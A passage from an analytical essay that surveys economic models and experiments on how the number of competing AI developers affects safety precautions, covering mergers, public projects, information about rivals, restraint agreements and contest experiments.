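Reckless behaviour can also spread by imitation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 teams that race in groups of N. Safe teams spend resources on precautions, while unsafe teams skip them and work s times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Some teams take precautions only as long as the others in their group do. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour has earned more.

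In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. Teams then earn more if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe, provided the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, that is 33 percent, whatever the size of the group. For safe behaviour to spread, however, the probability has to be above

1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

This threshold is 78 percent for two teams, 88 percent for three, 94 percent for five and 98 percent for ten. If the chance of a setback is 85 percent, safe behaviour spreads when teams race in pairs, but unsafe behaviour spreads when they race in threes.

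The threshold rises because a safe team gets its 1/N share of the prize only if every other team in its group is also safe, and larger groups are more likely to include an unsafe team. If one team in ten is unsafe, 81 percent of pairs consist only of safe teams, compared with 59 percent of groups of five. An unsafe team that avoids a setback always gets a share, and it gets the whole prize if all the others are safe.

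In the main model, a setback hits only the unsafe team, but in an extension it also hits the safe teams in the same group. The thresholds for short races stay the same, because a safe team racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. This corresponds to a very high relative prize, v. The result therefore fits a disaster that destroys an industry's profits better than one that kills everybody, where even the losers would have much to lose.

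### A careful public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a cautious public project can, in some circumstances, improve on a race between private firms. The Harris School of Public Policy describes the project as government-sponsored and putting safety before speed. It would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The school adds that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

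How much such a project helps depends heavily on who can cause the disaster. The next table shows a separate calculation using the earlier Tullock contest, with α = 1 and v = 0.5. The public project accepts a danger of only 2 percent, whatever the others do, and the government gives it enough resources to match the strength of each private developer.

| Rule for total risk | Two private developers | Three private developers | Two private developers and a public project |
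|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-developer | 9.1% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Separate hazards | 17.4% | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Winner-only | 14.3% | 18.2% | 11.1% |

The public project does the most good under the winner-only rule, because it wins a third of the time and is almost harmless when it does. Each private developer accepts a danger of 15.7 percent, which is higher than in a race of two but lower than the 18.2 percent in a race of three private firms. A firm that wins in place of the public project replaces a safe winner with a dangerous one, so it has more reason to be careful than if the third developer were private.

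Under separate hazards, the public project slightly raises total risk, even though it is much less dangerous than a third private developer. It would lower total risk only if its own danger were below about 0.9 percent. Under the worst-developer rule, the project slightly lowers total risk, but its caution has no effect, and the improvement comes entirely from reducing the private developers' chances of winning.

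One developer's restraint does not always make its rivals more careful. If a private developer in a race of two slows down and leaves its rival with a 60 percent chance of winning, the sensitivity of the rival's chance to a proportional rise in its strength falls from 0.25 to 0.24. The rival also has a larger expected prize to lose, so it takes more care too. But if one of three developers slows until its own chance is a quarter, the other two have three eighths each. Their sensitivity rises from 0.222 to 0.234, which more than outweighs the larger expected prize, and under separate hazards they become slightly less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that competitors slow down in return therefore does not hold for every contest.

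### Merging and splitting projects

A merger differs from a rival's exit because the merged developer keeps the resources of both firms. Suppose two of three equal developers merge, so that they build one system instead of two and are twice as strong as the third at the same level of precaution. In the same contest, total risk changes as follows.

| Rule for total risk | Three equal developers | Two of them merged |
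|---|---|---|
| Worst-developer | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Separate hazards | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Winner-only | 18.2% | 13.6% |

Under separate hazards, the merger removes one source of danger. Under the winner-only rule, the larger developer is more likely to win, and it takes more care because it has less to gain by hurrying. The worst-developer figure does not change because the third developer's rivals hold two thirds of the total strength with or without the merger, and the third developer now has the stronger reason to relax its precautions. The table also shows, in reverse, the effect of splitting the larger of two projects in half.

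Loury's results are another argument for mergers. He finds that, for a given number of firms, each invests more in research than is good for society. If research programmes become more efficient as they first grow, too many firms also enter. An entrant hopes partly to win a prize that another firm would have won anyway. In a dangerous race, the duplicated effort can also add to the danger. Dziuda suggests that governments could both limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

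Much of the benefit under separate hazards disappears if the merged developer keeps both of its old systems running, because each system would still be a source of danger.

Who controls the merged project can matter more than the merger itself. When three developers race under the worst-developer rule, two cautious ones with v = 0.1 and an eager one with v = 1, total risk is 14.3 percent. If the eager developer merges with a cautious one, total risk falls to 2.1 percent when the cautious partner takes charge, but only to 11.8 percent when the eager partner does. Merging is therefore most useful when it takes the decision away from the least cautious developer, who is also the least likely to agree to such a merger.

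A merger that alarms outsiders can lose most of its safety benefit or even increase total risk. Suppose the three equal developers, all with v = 0.5 again, are two American laboratories and a Chinese one, and the American laboratories merge into a national project. If the Chinese developer sees this as preparation for military dominance, it may consider losing much worse than before. If its v doubles to 1, total risk under the worst-developer rule is 14.3 percent after the merger, compared with 8.7 percent if the laboratories had stayed apart. Under separate hazards, total risk is 22.1 percent after the merger and 23.9 percent without it, so most of the improvement expected from the merger disappears. A merger that does not alarm the outsider avoids this added risk, which gives private companies an advantage over a government project in this respect.

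Putting all Western work into one project would also concentrate its power in few hands. Separate companies can expose one another's failures, and customers and officials can switch to another supplier if one behaves badly. The payoffs used here omit the loss of these checks, because in each model a safe victory is equally good for the world whoever wins. Someone who fears misuse of AI by its owners as much as they fear an accident could accept every figure in the table and still prefer several projects.

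## What rivals know about one another's ability

If only the winner can cause the disaster, a newcomer can lower total risk by winning. The best of five teams is probably more capable than the better of two, and a more capable team can take more precaution and still win. Total risk can therefore fall even if no team takes more care than before. Under separate hazards, by contrast, total risk rose even though each developer became more careful.

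In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. It never lowers the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when every team knows every team's capability.

### When each team knows only its own ability

A team with capability x is abler than one rival with probability x/μ, and abler than all N − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)^(N−1). This is also its chance of winning, because abler teams end up with higher scores. If the team takes slightly less precaution, it overtakes rivals that are a little abler than itself. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance for teams of every capability if each chooses

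s = x/K, where K = eN − e + 1

Teams with a capability of K or more take complete precaution, s = 1.

With two teams and e = μ = 1, K is 2, so a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses s = 0.3 and has a score of 0.3. If it lowers s to 0.29, it beats rivals with capabilities up to 0.62, and its chance of winning rises from 60 to 62 percent. A win is worth 0.3 more than a loss, so the team gains 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. But it also loses 0.01 in the 60 percent of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain because 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006.

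K rises with each team that joins, so a team of given capability is never more careful when it faces more rivals. With e = 0.5, a team of capability 1 chooses s = 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four. A 1 percent rise in x/μ raises its chance of winning by about 1 percent against one rival and about 4 percent against four. Adding rivals therefore increases its potential gain from cutting precaution relative to its potential loss.

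Total risk is the average danger from the winner:

1 − Nμ/((N + 1)K) if μ is below K

K^N/((N + 1)μ^N) otherwise

With e = 0.5, these formulas give the following risks.

| Teams (N) | μ = 1 | μ = 4 | μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 63% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 68% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 83% | 34% | 17% |

Every extra team makes the race more dangerous when capability matters little compared with risk-taking (μ = 1), but going from two teams to five lowers the risk when capability matters a lot. Armstrong and his co-authors explain that only weak teams take risks in this version of the race, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

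This explanation omits that adding teams also raises the capability level at which a team stops taking risks. At μ = 5, that level doubles from 1.5 to 3 as the field grows from two teams to five. The share of teams that take some risk rises from 30 to 60 percent, and average precaution falls from 0.85 to 0.70. However, the winner takes some risk in only 7.8 percent of races with five teams, compared with 9 percent of races with two. When the winner of a five-team race does take a risk, its capability is usually close to the level at which it would stop, so its average danger is one in six, compared with one in three in a two-team race.

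At μ = 4, the winner takes risks in 24 percent of races with five teams, compared with 14 percent with two. Total risk is slightly lower with five teams only because the risks the winner takes are smaller on average.

The improvement doesn't last as more teams join. K rises without limit, but no team's capability can exceed μ, so eventually even the most capable teams cut their precaution. At μ = 5, risk is lowest with four teams, and with ten teams it is almost six times as high as with two.

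The benefit is also mostly confined to races that are already fairly safe. With e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is between about 3.8 and the point where both risks become negligible. At μ = 3.8, the risk with two teams is already only about 5 percent. When enmity is very low, however, with e below one seventh, a third team lowers total risk at any μ, though sometimes by very little. With e = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the risk falls only from 69.7 to 68.8 percent.

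These results depend on the winner-only rule. If each team's lack of precaution could independently cause a disaster, the choices made at μ = 5 would produce a total risk of 28 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Teams would choose differently in that case, but the comparison shows how much risk the losing teams' choices would add in the larger race.

The newcomer's ability must also be independent of the others'. A laboratory that splits in two adds a competitor, but the halves are likely to be about equally able, so the highest ability among the competitors hardly rises. Armstrong and colleagues add that the halves would also have to forget each other's capabilities, which former colleagues would find difficult.

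### How crowded it is at the top

When teams do not know even their own capability, the effect of adding rivals depends on how close the best teams are likely to be. A small cut in precaution changes the outcome only if the team that makes it would otherwise have come a close second. Each of the N teams comes second with probability 1/N. Suppose the leader is ahead by less than a small amount ε with probability gε, where g measures how common near ties for first place are. The marginal chance of winning is then g/N.

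The cost of cutting precaution is proportional to the team's chance of winning anyway, 1/N. The balance is therefore

se × g/N = 1/N, or s = 1/(eg)

The number of competitors, N, affects precaution only if it affects g. When all capabilities up to μ are equally likely, g is N/μ, which gives Armstrong's result of s = μ/(eN).

Armstrong and his co-authors do not consider other distributions, but the formula also covers the exponential one, the earlier case in which N cancels out. If the chance of exceeding a capability x is exp(−λx), the leader is ahead of the second team by more than Δ with probability exp(−λΔ), for any number of teams. So g is λ, the marginal chance of winning is λ/N, and

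s = 1/(eλ), or complete precaution if this is above 1

With a heavier tail, extra teams make the race safer. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance that a team exceeds a given level falls to a quarter when that level doubles. Exceptional teams are therefore common enough that the best of many teams tends to be far ahead. The next table compares the three distributions with e = 1, each scaled to give a risk of 50 percent with two teams.

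| Teams (N) | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 1% |

The teams have the same motives and lack of information in all three columns, so a different assumption, as simple as Armstrong's, can give the opposite result. The Pareto figures are not very reassuring, because they depend on one team in a field of ten being so far ahead that haste hardly matters.

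If each team knows its own capability, a team of given capability does not become more careful as rivals join, even if capability is distributed differently. Its chance of winning is still its chance of beating one rival raised to the power N − 1, so it becomes more sensitive to its chance of beating each rival as N grows. Extra teams can still lower total risk only by making the winner more capable.

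### Whether openness makes the race safer

Adding teams can affect total risk differently in otherwise identical races, depending on what the teams know. With uniformly distributed capabilities, e = 0.5 and μ = 4, Armstrong's formulas give these risks.

| Teams (N) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
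| 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

Going from two teams to five leaves the risk unchanged in the first column, slightly lowers it in the second and more than doubles it in the third. A strong leader that knows only its own capability stays careful because, unlike the leader of a public race, it cannot see when a rival is close.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and they call the danger from greater knowledge an "information hazard". But when capability matters little and enmity is moderate, the risk can be lower if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, it is 42 percent in the public case and 56 percent in the private one.

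All these figures assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a measure of decisiveness, m, which is on a different scale from α. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

Their model has only two states, so N never varies. They remark that safety falls as the number of states rises when nobody knows any state's capability, but they don't test this by adding a state. That claim need not hold if capability has no upper limit, as the exponential and Pareto cases show.

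Ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge in this model. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on luck. In an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6. If luck plays a large part, two states that know they are equally capable gain less from a small cut in precaution, so they become much more careful. A weak state that does not know its rival's capability increases its precaution less, and luck gives it more chances to win despite its carelessness.

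Luck might weaken the benefit of having more teams, because the most capable team would no longer always win. But it would also reduce every team's reward for cutting precaution, and a model of two states can't show which effect is larger as more teams join.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the model with arms races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted of the Soviet Union's missile production, perhaps hoping to discourage the United States from competing. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States, believing itself behind, rapidly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The authors argue that a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly demonstrated Soviet capabilities and spurred the United States,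 a close second, to launch a satellite within four months.

These cases fit the model loosely at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and building missiles quickly is not the same as taking less precaution with each one. Still, the missile race shows that states respond to their rivals' perceived strength rather than their actual strength.

An additional rival that is too weak to win can still make others hurry if they cannot see its weakness. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In Armstrong's public race, by contrast, a newcomer known to be far behind changes nothing, because the leader's precaution depends only on the second team.

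A visible gap in ability may not reassure every rival if they are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a dangerous technology, finds that a laggard waits to deploy until it catches up if hostility is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

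AI companies probably know more about their own systems than about their rivals', which is why firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hide new capabilities until deployment. This secrecy could favour having more rivals in the narrow conditions where the second column of the table falls. But Gan notes in a summary of their work that hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to sustain.

### Learning from a rival's release

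A developer can also watch a rival to find out how dangerous the technology is. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms whose AI systems may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. A safe system earns a firm 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays a liability, L, and then withdraws it. The systems may share flaws, so one firm's failure can be a warning to the other.

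A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later. Suppose each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, L is 1, tests are perfect and the first to release keeps 90 percent of the market. An immediate release on average loses 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in the first period. Since the tests would reveal any danger, the two firms together do best by waiting.

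The firms may still race. If the correlation between the two systems' safety is 0.5, both are safe with a probability of 33 percent. When both are safe, going first brings a firm an extra 40 percentage points of the market, which is worth about 0.13 on average. This exceeds the loss of 0.10, so each firm releases at once whatever the other does. If the systems' safety is unrelated, both are safe only 20 percent of the time, and the advantage is worth about 0.08. Each firm then releases early only if it expects the other to, because sharing the market also halves each firm's first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

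With poorer tests, the firms can have the opposite problem. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent, and a test detects only three quarters of unsafe systems. L is still 1, and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms release at once, they can expect to earn 0.20 in total, compared with 0.14 if both wait. But a firm that goes first can expect only 0.04, while its rival can expect 0.16 because it learns from the release without taking the risk. Each firm can expect 0.07 if both wait, so neither wants to go first.

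This waiting is excessive only when judged by the firms' joint profits. Choi and colleagues show that if an unsafe system does enough damage to society and the two periods count equally, it is best overall that neither firm releases early. The right level of liability would align the firms' joint interests with society's, but each firm could still want to release before the other. They therefore suggest encouraging more varied technical approaches and reducing the advantage of going first, for example by supporting openly available AI models. Where these measures are not enough, they see a case for direct regulation.

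The model has only two firms, so its results don't determine whether a third would make racing or waiting more likely. A third firm would give the others another release to learn from, but it would also be another rival that might release first.

This model also differs from a shared catastrophe because only the firm that releases an unsafe system pays the liability. Its rival may even gain when that firm leaves the market, and in the second period the rival can use what it learned from the failure. If the first failure were a catastrophe for everyone, a firm that let others go first would still suffer the full loss, and there would be no second period in which to use what it had learned.

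## Whether many rivals can hold back together

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses its precaution once and cannot respond to its rivals. If developers can watch one another for years, each may hold back because it expects the others to resume racing if it doesn't. This shared restraint usually becomes harder to maintain as more developers join, but it depends less on threats when a disaster would harm them all.

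### The price-cartel benchmark

Economists know the same problem from price cartels. Suppose N equal firms agree to charge what a monopolist would, so that each earns 1/N of the monopoly profit every year. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for a year. The others then start a price war, and nobody earns anything again. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of profit a year from now. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1/(N(1 − δ)) years of monopoly profit and cheating is worth one year, so the agreement holds if

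δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

For a cartel to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. In a larger cartel, a firm that cheats can take more of the market from the others and has a smaller share of its own to lose in the price war that follows.

The condition also limits how long cheating can go unnoticed. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, an agreement between two firms survives even if the price war starts seven years after the cheating does. The limit is about four years with three firms, about two years with five, and 13 months with ten. Larger groups therefore need to detect cheating sooner, even though having more members to watch makes it harder to detect.

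Rivals in a technology race may have less opportunity to punish a cheat than firms in a market do. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the race ends for some outside reason, the discount factor cannot be above 0.8, and no more than five firms can keep the agreement. If a year of cheating is enough to win the race for good, the others cannot punish the cheat at all.

### What a shared disaster adds

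The cartel faces no shared disaster, so only the threat of a price war keeps its members cooperating. In a dangerous race, a developer that hurries also endangers itself, so it has a reason to hold back even if its rivals would not retaliate.

To see how strong this reason is, suppose the others never punish cheating. A firm that cheats takes the whole market for one year and then returns to its usual share, but a disaster during that year may destroy everything, including the year's profit. With δ = 0.9 and two firms, holding back is worth 5 years of monopoly profit, and cheating is worth 5.5 if there is no disaster. Cheating is therefore worth less than holding back once the chance of disaster is above 9 percent. In the last column of the table, a disaster also destroys something else that each firm values as much as the whole market, such as its other business or its owners' lives.

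| Firms (N) | Discount factor the cartel needs | Disaster risk that deters cheating, profits only | The same, with more to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 9% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 17% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 47% | 7.6% |

When a disaster would destroy only profits, fear of it restrains a firm much less if the firm has many rivals, because each firm's share of those profits is small. The number of rivals matters less when the firm has much else to lose.

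The shared disaster may also make rivals doubt that anyone would carry out the threat to resume racing. Firms that punish a rival with a price war lose money, but renewed racing could kill the punishers or destroy their industry.

### A race beside a moving safety threshold

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can never restart once it stops. In their other model, from September 2026, two firms can slow down, stop and speed up at any time, so if one breaks an agreement, the other can respond by racing.

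Safety research moves a threshold forward at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can strike only while the more advanced firm is past the threshold. The firms are "racing" if both go at full speed, and "pacing" if both move forward with the threshold.

Each firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's. As an example that is not in the paper, suppose a firm at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 percent a year. The threshold moves at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same however far a firm has gone past it. The firms' behavior then depends on the size of that hazard.

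If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, only racing can last. Profits grow at 40 − 30 = 10 percent a year when both firms race and at 5 percent when both pace. The extra growth from racing outweighs the danger. A firm that races is assured of at least what it would earn if both raced, so neither would agree to less.

If the hazard is between 5 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if the other will race regardless. A firm in that position loses 30 percent a year to its rival's progress whether or not it slows down, and slowing to the threshold would halve its own 40 percent.

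Above 20 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not. A firm that is slightly ahead can drop back to the threshold, which removes the danger until its rival catches up. At this level of danger, even that short period of safety is worth more than the lost growth.

In general, the two cutoffs are

(1 − g) × (growth from own progress − loss from rival's progress)

(1 − g) × growth from own progress

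If the danger grows as the firms go further past the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing as unattractive as the growing one does.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with the threshold give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the illustration, the lower cutoff falls from 5 to 1 percent and the upper one from 20 to 4 percent. A hazard of 4.5 percent, which previously ruled out pacing, would then rule out constant racing. A greater hazard also favours pacing, as does greater patience if the danger grows during the race.

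Between the cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead would earn about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing if its rival will never slow. If the rival would catch up and then join it at the threshold, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety, and the leader would choose it.

Once the firms are far enough past the threshold, they do better by continuing to race, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

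In the model, the threat to race forever after a breach is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then each firm's best reply to a rival that races. This threat lets the firms keep to the threshold whenever both prefer pacing to racing. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, the firms don't need the threat, because each does best by staying at the threshold while its rival does.

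Cooperation between firms can still be dangerous. Under some conditions, two firms can earn more by taking turns than by pacing, with one racing into danger while the other waits. Each accepts its rival's lead because its own turn will come. The illustration meets these conditions at a hazard of 10 percent, so an agreement that suits both firms could still put everyone else at risk.

### When progress is hidden

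In the main version of this model, firms see each other's progress immediately. In an extension, a firm can hide a new capability until deployment, which comes after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can never close, because the rival cannot go faster than full speed. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes secret racing more tempting.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to the same illustration, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year.

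| Hazard past the threshold, per year | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 8 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 3 years 4 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 8 years |
| 25% | Pacing | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is moderate, because at 4 percent firms don't hold back even with openness, and at 25 percent they hold back without it. The paper suggests that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, such as by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

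This extension uses a less demanding definition of equilibrium, under which two firms that start level may still race however high the hazard. A firm cannot reduce the danger by slowing down if its rival continues at full speed.

### From two firms to many

All of these proofs concern two firms, but Fudenberg and Koh remark in *Racing to Ruin* that one of their arguments extends to any number. With two firms, either can stop first because the other will follow. The same reasoning applies to more firms by working backwards from the last one still developing, so ten firms can stop as early as two can.

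This chain requires every firm to see every stop immediately and to count on all the others to reason in the same way. Suppose instead that each firm waits to see the previous one stop, and that this takes three months. Dangerous development then continues after the first stop for three months with two firms and 27 months with ten. At a hazard of 2 percent a month, the chance of disaster after the first stop is about 6 percent with two firms and 42 percent with ten. A single firm that never stops keeps the danger going, because in this model only the most advanced technology matters.

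When trust is very low, seeing a rival's decision somewhat sooner can even make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with two firms in which, if their unit of time is taken as a year, further development is likely to cause a disaster within about a year. Each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, two rational firms can still both stop at once, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If the news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 years, each would rather continue until it has proof, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the news arrives faster still, a firm can stop first and let its rival see it.

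### When one laboratory holds back

In Gan's model, AI laboratories cannot punish one another, because each chooses one pace for the whole race. But they can respond if a rival publicly commits to going slower. When all N laboratories are moving at nearly the same speed, the others slow down too if the commercial prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of each laboratory's other business, and speed up if it is less.

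As in the earlier Tullock contest, a laboratory that holds back gives its rivals a larger expected prize to protect. When there are three or more laboratories, holding back also makes a head start more valuable to those rivals. As N grows and the typical chance of winning shrinks, the first effect weakens and the second strengthens, so it takes a much larger prize to make rivals slow down.

The last two columns of the table show what happens when one laboratory gives up its chance of winning. They give the gain each of the other laboratories would get from a month's head start, before and after that change, as a share of its total expected earnings. Both columns use Gan's main assumption that the prize is worth three times a laboratory's other business.

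| Laboratories (N) | Rivals slow if the prize exceeds this multiple | Gain from a month's head start, all level | The same, after one gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.25% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50% | 2.25% |
| 4 | 8 | 2.41% | 2.50% |
| 5 | 15 | 2.25% | 2.41% |

When two laboratories race, any restraint by one leads the other to hurry less. With four or five laboratories and this prize, restraint by one gives the others slightly more reason to hurry. Three laboratories are exactly at the threshold between these cases, so a small act of restraint by one doesn't change the others' pace, but a large one slows them down.

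Gan calculates the effect of large restraint for three laboratories that would otherwise each spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research.

| Research share of the laboratory that holds back | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one holds back | Chance of catastrophe if all adopt that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None holds back | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
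| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The share of 0.06 percent would maximize the three laboratories' joint earnings. When one laboratory adopts it alone, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about 27 percent of the reduction from a common rule. Most of that drop comes from the laboratory's own slower pace. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their response accounts for only four of the 18 points.

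A laboratory that holds back alone arrives about four years after its rivals under Gan's formulas, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. If its other business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, its expected value after allowing for the risk of catastrophe is 0.38, compared with 0.48 in the full race. Each of its rivals can expect about 1.0. If all three hold back, each can expect about 1.6. Every laboratory would therefore prefer that all three hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone.

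### Rules that bind everyone

A common rule works much better than one laboratory acting alone, even if the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months. Gan finds that such a rule can reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent. One laboratory cannot get it below 57 percent by adopting the jointly best pace on its own.

However, laboratories would not keep such a rule voluntarily. At the jointly best pace, a further month of delay by all three would add 0.25 percent to safety, just enough to offset receiving their profits a month later. A laboratory that secretly arrives a month early gives up only its own third of that safety, about 0.08 percent, and gains 2.75 percent in better odds and earlier profits, so its gain is 33 times its loss. The multiple is 20 for two laboratories, 43 for four and 50 for five, whether a newcomer adds its own hazard or the industry's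 total hazard stays fixed. A larger group therefore needs stronger enforcement.

Rules about safety work do not remove this temptation. Gan considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 agreement in which six technology companies promised safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. If it led every laboratory to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, three racing laboratories in the model would also raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. The calculation does not assess how well the audits would work.

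Sharing discoveries could remove the temptation to hurry, even without a speed limit. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would move all of them towards danger together. Gan shows that they would then choose the jointly best pace on their own, however many there were. Publication must be complete and immediate for this result to hold, because delays or secret research would restore some of the reward for hurrying. Publication would also help foreign competitors, whose response the model leaves out.

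## What experiments and real contests show as rivals are added

The models predict how developers will respond to another rival if the developers calculate well and expect the others to do the same. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, but most cover only part of the problem. Some vary the number of rivals for a prize but include no disaster, while others vary the size of a group facing a shared loss but include no prize. Real contests have higher stakes and more experienced contestants, but researchers usually can't control who enters.

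### Spending that does not fall

The argument that more rivals calm a race depends on extra effort adding less to a contestant's chance of winning as rivals are added. The same effect should make each contestant in a larger raffle spend less. Lim and colleagues tested this prediction in a Pittsburgh laboratory with 156 people, who played in groups of two, four or nine. In each of ten rounds, every player received 1,200 tokens and chose how many to spend competing for a prize worth 1,000. One randomly chosen round determined the players' earnings, at $1 for every 100 tokens.

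| Players (N) | Predicted spending per player | Actual spending per player | Actual spending by the group | Average gain or loss per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 662 | +169 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 1,200 | −50 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 2,934 | −215 |

Players in groups of nine were predicted to spend 60 percent less each than players in pairs. The actual difference was under 2 percent, and none of the differences between group sizes was statistically significant. Together, nine players spent almost three times the value of the prize.

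In larger groups, more players spent little or nothing, but others spent a great deal, a change the averages don't show. If spending stands for carelessness, this wider spread would be dangerous under the worst-developer rule, because a larger group is more likely to include an extreme spender.

Practice did not help much. Given what the others were spending, a player in a group of nine would have earned most by spending nothing. When players changed their spending, they moved towards the more profitable choice 65 percent of the time in pairs and 49 percent of the time in groups of nine, which is no better than chance. People may therefore be furthest from equilibrium in large fields, where Polborn's model predicts the most care.

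If developers behaved like these players, total risk under separate hazards would be much higher than the model predicts. In the earlier Tullock contest with v = 0.5, nine developers face a total risk of 34 percent if each takes the extra care the model predicts, but 58 percent if each stays as careless as a developer in a race of two.

This result may not be typical. Lim and colleagues review three earlier studies, which mostly found that individuals spend less when they face more rivals. Unlike Lim and colleagues' experiment, those studies did not combine repeated rounds, a fixed prize and different players for each group size. People might also be more careful when they risk a catastrophe than when they risk a few dollars' worth of tokens.

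The raffle is also only one kind of contest. In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, van Soest and colleagues conclude, much as Drugov and Ryvkin do, that the distribution of luck determines whether more contestants increase or reduce effort. A raffle experiment cannot show which kind of luck AI developers face.

### Cooperation among two, three and four firms

Other experiments test whether competitors can hold back together. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had participants run firms and choose how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so every firm would earn more if all produced less.

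Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and production costs nothing. The firms' combined profit is highest when they produce 50 units in total, so total output near 50 is a sign of cooperation. If each firm maximizes only its own profit, they produce 67 units with two firms, 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five.

Huck and colleagues found some cooperation in markets with two firms. Markets with three firms tended to settle at the selfish equilibrium. In markets with four or five, firms never cooperated and typically produced at least the equilibrium amount.

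Later experiments mostly agree, according to the review in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. In one, output became more cooperative when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again when it fell to two. In another, groups of two firms cooperated more often than groups of three, although the difference was not significant among participants who were managers.

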